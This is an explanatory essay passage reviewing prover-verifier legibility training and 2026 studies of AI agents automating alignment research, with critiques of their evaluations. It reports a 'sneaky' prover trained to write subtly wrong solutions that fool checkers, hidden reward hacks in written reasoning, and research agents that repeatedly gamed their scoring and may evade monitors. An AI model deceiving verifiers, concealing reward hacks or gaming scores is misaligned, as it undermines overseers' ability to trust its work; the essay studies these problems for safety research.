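Training also worked poorly when the verifier was too small or too large. Results were similar for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. One of them, given a problem about the age of a girl's father, wrote at length about introducing "useful notations" and answered 385. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but illegibly, and the verifier did not become more robust.

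The authors suspect that the smallest verifier was too weak to check the maths, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also accept that better training settings might have fixed both cases. If the limits are real, it is unclear where a human checker would fall between them. People may be far less capable than a future model and still resemble the large verifier in one respect, since language models are good at predicting human mistakes.

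### The human tests and the legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions under the same 45-second limit, without calculators or scratch paper. The solutions came from the initial model, the model trained only for correct answers, and the helpful prover in successive rounds. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. It also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because a prover's solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect. The results therefore apply to problems that the model gets right only some of the time.

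The contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the initial model's, even though the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. Its solutions were also much easier to check than those of the model trained only for correctness. This is a good result, but narrower than "training improved legibility" suggests, because the solutions were no easier to check than they had been before training.

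The evidence that people can be deceived is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, people's accuracy in checking the sneaky prover's solutions fell over training. But according to an appendix, this result comes from a potentially flawed pilot, in which ten people had a minute to check each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, though practice could also have made it look smaller.

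The team also had GPT-4 rate small portions of the incorrect solutions, which gave separate evidence that the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In later rounds the worst portion still got a very low rating, but the average rose, so the mistakes were becoming more localised. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but then calculates 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3 it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, does the remaining arithmetic correctly and arrives at 75.

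Keeping the solutions legible reduced accuracy, and the helpful prover improved half as much as the model trained purely for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60 per cent and 80 per cent respectively. This loss is called the legibility tax, and it gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to train for legibility.

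Kirchner, Chen and their co-authors thought they might have overestimated the tax. Their prover had to solve each problem and explain it in the same text, its chain of thought, so making the explanation readable may have interfered with the reasoning. They suggested letting one model reason without having to be readable and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification. They also worried that training the chain of thought directly could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised shortcuts in written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of raising the score without doing the task) that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to figures quoted from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google did not test prover-verifier training,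 so this supports the general worry but does not show that the 2024 method has the same effect.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee built the second model, which they called a translator. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only to get correct answers. The translator, which starts from the same base model, rewrites each solution for a smaller verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, and loses reward if it changes the answer. In its faithful role, it also loses reward if the solver was wrong and the rewrite makes the mistake more convincing than average. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and has to argue for a different one.

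On 1,024 test problems, the base model got 9.6 per cent right, the trained solver 57.0 and the translator 56.9. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee's reproduction of the 2024 method reached only 22.3 per cent. This isn't a clean comparison, because they used different models and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They also point out that their reproduced prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may have caused part of the loss.

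They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their samples gives some reason to doubt it. In the sample problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168 without showing the final addition. The sneaky translator goes through the same steps and answers 126. The reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right, though the wordier translation from before training included it. A translation also counts as faithful whenever its final answer matches the solver's, even if it doesn't describe how the solver reached that answer.

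### The limits of a single message

In the 2024 game, the prover sends one solution and the verifier scores it without asking questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) object that this protocol, which comes from Anil and colleagues, has important theoretical limitations. With a single message, the prover can establish answers to problems in the class NP, which have short proofs that the verifier can check quickly, such as a completed sudoku. Several rounds of questions and answers extend this to PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes problems such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in certain board games, for which there may be no short written proof.

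They also prove that once the restrictions on the players in Anil and colleagues' game are relaxed, an equilibrium need not correspond to a valid proof system, or vice versa. This is a reason not to rely on such theorems when the players are language models, though it doesn't refute Theorem 1, which has its own assumptions. Another difficulty is that soundness concerns the worst case, while ordinary training reduces the average error. Hammond and Adam-Day propose a game with several rounds that restores the correspondence by using worst-case losses, but acknowledge that finding its equilibria is far from straightforward.

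The first objection matters little for grade-school maths, because a written solution is already a short proof. It would matter more for a long research argument, where being able to ask about a doubtful step would help a checker. Kirchner and Chen's team listed games with several turns as future work and expected them to need much less training data.

### The need for known answers

The experiments used one dataset of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions. Kirchner and his co-authors acknowledged this limitation and wanted to move on to harder maths, programming and human preferences. They argued that the method applies to any task with a finite set of final answers. They also noted that some judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

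A more serious limit is that the method needs known correct answers, which most alignment research doesn't have. The team needed the correct answer to every problem, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Nobody had to rate the solutions for clarity during training, which OpenAI counts as an advantage, and this does remove one source of flawed human judgement. But each solution's label depends on its final answer, so a solution whose mistakes cancel out counts as correct, even though the contractors had to judge the reasoning as well.

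Kirchner and his coauthors replied that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers might stay legible on problems without them. This would require generalization similar to the kind weak-to-strong training relies on. They expected training on a diverse set of fields to help, but couldn't test this with only one dataset. They also suggested that, where answers are missing, a verifier might use other signals, such as whether several solutions agree, though a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

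## AI agents that carry out alignment research

When a research problem has known answers, an automatic score can show whether a new idea worked, so an AI agent can try one idea after another without a person judging each. In 2026 Kirchner co-wrote two studies at Anthropic that tested such agents, which he and his co-authors call automated alignment researchers (AARs). AARs do much more than the tools he and his colleagues planned in 2022, because they come up with the experiments as well as coding them.

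### The April study: nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem itself. The agents had to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) on a chat preference task. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student was one with four billion. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated workspace with some helper code but no correct labels. A typical cycle went like this:

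1. The agent proposes an idea, and often checks the assumption behind it with a cheap experiment.
2. It writes the training code, trains the student and has it answer the test questions.
3. It sends the answers to a separate server, which holds the correct labels and returns the PGR.
4. It posts what it learned to a forum that all nine agents share, reads the other agents' findings and decides what to try next.

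The team did not impose this order. In early trials, a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse because it pushed them into full training runs on untested ideas.

The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The two authors who had tuned earlier methods by hand reached 0.23. The comparison was uneven because the humans were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked far longer. The agents could also request a score as often as they liked, so the winning method's result probably reflected luck on the test questions as well as the method's quality.

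Results on other tasks are better evidence. The team applied two of the methods to datasets on checking maths and code, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score is half the method's score on chat but double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the large model's guesses before training, which are much poorer for code.

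### One discovered method, and its failure on a production model

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how much can depend on those guesses. It prompts the untrained large model to choose the better answer, using several wordings and both orders of the two answers. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of comparison, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's judgments with the large model's.

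Suppose the large model gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of being better, while the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on comparisons like this one, then

P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

and the corrected label still leans towards A. If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, the same sum gives 0.21 and the label goes to B. The method trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the student's answers to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and goes round this cycle twice. It resembles the confidence loss of 2023, which also let the large model's opinion compete with the label, but it works out how far to trust the label for each example.

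The team tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved results by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but the research post identifies it as this one.) The model's initial preferences between answers in the production data were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the opening guess is close to 50 per cent, the result depends entirely on the supervisor's label.

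Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked it only for a one-word choice without letting it reason first. Their explanation may be right, but the result comes from one trial of one method. They also accept that, more generally, the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

### The August study: ten alignment failures

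In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, moved from one research problem to a set of practical ones. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They applied these methods to small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

A run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five more agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not use benchmark data, or train the small model on their own answers or those of any stronger model.

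The score on each benchmark is the share of the distance to perfection that a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling. Agents worked on three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 give about 0.43, a little below their ordinary average of 0.5. But if a method leaves any one benchmark where it started, the whole score is zero, however well the others went. The best methods that Chen and colleagues report closed between 26 and 96 per cent:

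| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states what it privately knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys an instruction hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
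| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, the team held back one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks were similar to the ones the agents saw, such as new games from the same collection, while others changed the task considerably. The team also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a model then grades the conversation. In these audits, the methods outperformed the untrained model on almost every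 failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Petri is the stronger test, because the team had already used the held-back benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit. Agents that worked towards a single benchmark found no methods that generalized, which supports the April study's advice to develop methods on several datasets at once.

The check on side effects was much weaker. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, grade-school maths and instruction-following, and rejected it only if its confidence interval fell wholly below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. An appendix shows that instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Two of those five targeted prompt injection and jailbreaks,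 where the bad behaviour is a form of following instructions, so some of their gain may come from the model following instructions less in general. Chen and colleagues later renamed the study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and now write in its abstract that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

### The comparison with human researchers

To compare the agents with people, the team paid 28 researchers for 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The team then implemented their ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

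The humans, however, never saw a score. An agent whose method scored zero could find out which benchmark had not improved and try again, which is a large advantage when one bad result reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high.

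The agents' lead over humans also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, against 20 per cent for the average human proposal. That compares the best method from a long search with a typical first attempt. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

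Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Cost is a good argument for this arrangement, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the team paid its human researchers $150. The result does not show that an agent has better ideas than an experienced researcher who can also run experiments.

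### Vague directions and specific ideas

The two studies seem to conflict on whether agents need human guidance. In April the agents did much better when each had a different starting direction. The directions were short and deliberately vague. One, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without using labels). Without these directions, all nine agents soon settled on a few similar approaches, and their final PGR was a little under three times the human baseline.

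In August the team ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either.

These results are compatible if the April directions helped mainly by getting the agents to explore different approaches. A vague direction can do this without committing an agent to a plan. In an early April trial, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and progress was much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. In August, an agent given a human idea could drop it after a fair try, so a bad idea did little lasting damage.

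Exploring different approaches also seems to have mattered less in August. The agents without a human idea had read the same survey of published methods, and the literature already contained good solutions for many of these failures. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used versions of one published technique, but the scores kept rising. When the team made two agents propose only methods that a model judged to be novel, the results in Petri were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is reasonable for well-studied failures, though people chose the failures, benchmarks and rules, and wrote much of the literature the agents started from.

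### Mini-papers, gaming and "alien science"

The August agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to check by rerunning them. The team therefore required a "mini-paper" for each method before training. It had to explain the motivation, cite at least five earlier works, and set out the training objective, the data and the settings. The system then froze the text so that an agent could not change its explanation after seeing the result. A monitoring model compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to repeat the experiment.

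This is a sensible defence against after-the-fact explanations, and it gives human readers somewhere to start. It does less to ensure understanding, because a mini-paper can accurately describe a method even when nobody knows why the method works. Another copy of the model that wrote the mini-paper also checks its accuracy.

Agents in both studies sometimes gamed the scoring. The April team disqualified the cases it detected, but nobody on the team had predicted them, and the agents found new ways to game the scoring after the team patched the old ones. In the August study, a monitor flagged 2.4 per cent of the runs, and none of the methods the study reports was flagged. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since the model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning, but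 adds that this might not hold for future models.

Honest research could also become hard to follow. Wen and colleagues use the term "alien science" for ideas that humans would not have considered and may be unable to verify. They give a mild example from their own results, a method with a PGR of 0.75 that keeps only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the way the large model already groups similar texts. They could still understand this method, and they report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect ideas that are hard to verify to emerge if training rewards only the outcome, and they suggest legibility training for the agents as a remedy. Neither study tried this on research agents. The 2024 method needs known correct answers, which are usually unavailable for a research agent's explanation of its own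 method.

### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

The last experiment in the August study is the closest to the original Superalignment plan, in which AI systems help align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The checkpoint had been through some early alignment training but not most of the usual process. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures together. The team rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more aware that it was being evaluated.

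In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through full production training, reached 72 per cent.

This is a striking result for so little data, but the comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it selected its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The study also measures only ten failures, and the team did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The weaker model was only two points below the stronger one it was improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability (156 and 158). The gap between people and a superhuman system could be much larger.

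### Whether anyone can score the hardest work

The April study leads Wen and colleagues to think that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, meaning scores that agents can optimize without overfitting. Anthropic adds that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. It also hopes that agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields. Developers could then use that method to train agents to judge work that is hard to score, such as planning a research project. The trial on Sonnet 4 gives little support to this hope so far.

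The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had divided alignment research into three kinds a year earlier, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Some research only has to make a number go up, and he puts improving weak-to-strong generalization in this group. Most empirical alignment work is more like ordinary science, where interpreting an experiment takes judgement but further experiments can correct that judgement. The third kind, which he calls conceptual, includes identifying new threats and deciding on an overall strategy. People can only do this work by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

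Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He expects evaluation problems to slow the automation of other sciences too, which would give companies strong commercial reasons to solve them. He also thinks automated empirical research could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, though he expects safe superintelligence to require them.

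In a less hopeful paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. There is no score for the final judgement of whether the next model is safe to deploy. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect tests and decide how much weight to give them.

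They must also combine evidence whose errors are related. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten fail because they share a false assumption, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 per cent. Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents with the same weights and training data probably share more, and training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. In most fields later results would expose such an error, but here the developer may have deployed the model by then.

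Bowkis and colleagues class the April study as an early stage of automation, in which people still choose the target. They expect more trouble once agents design the measures as well, because a flaw in a measure carries over into all the research that optimizes for it. The claim that evaluation is the new bottleneck is probably right for problems like the August ten, and people can build more benchmarks for those. For judging a model's overall safety, evaluation was already the hard part, and faster experiments don't remove that difficulty.

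Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They cite the argument as a reason for choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, and they list rare or unknown failures, which have no benchmark, as a way automated alignment could go wrong. In their original post, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, they mention only benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate, since people chose the benchmarks and AI models grade some of them.

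*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, autumn 2026) distinguishes research from the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. It argues that the two differ in what automation requires and in how much harm a subtly misaligned agent could do. By this distinction, the April study automates empirical research, while Sonnet 5's work on the Opus checkpoint is direct alignment. *Aligning Autoresearch*, also from autumn 2026, studied agents that create benchmarks, the task that Wen and colleagues expect to become the bottleneck. It found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks.
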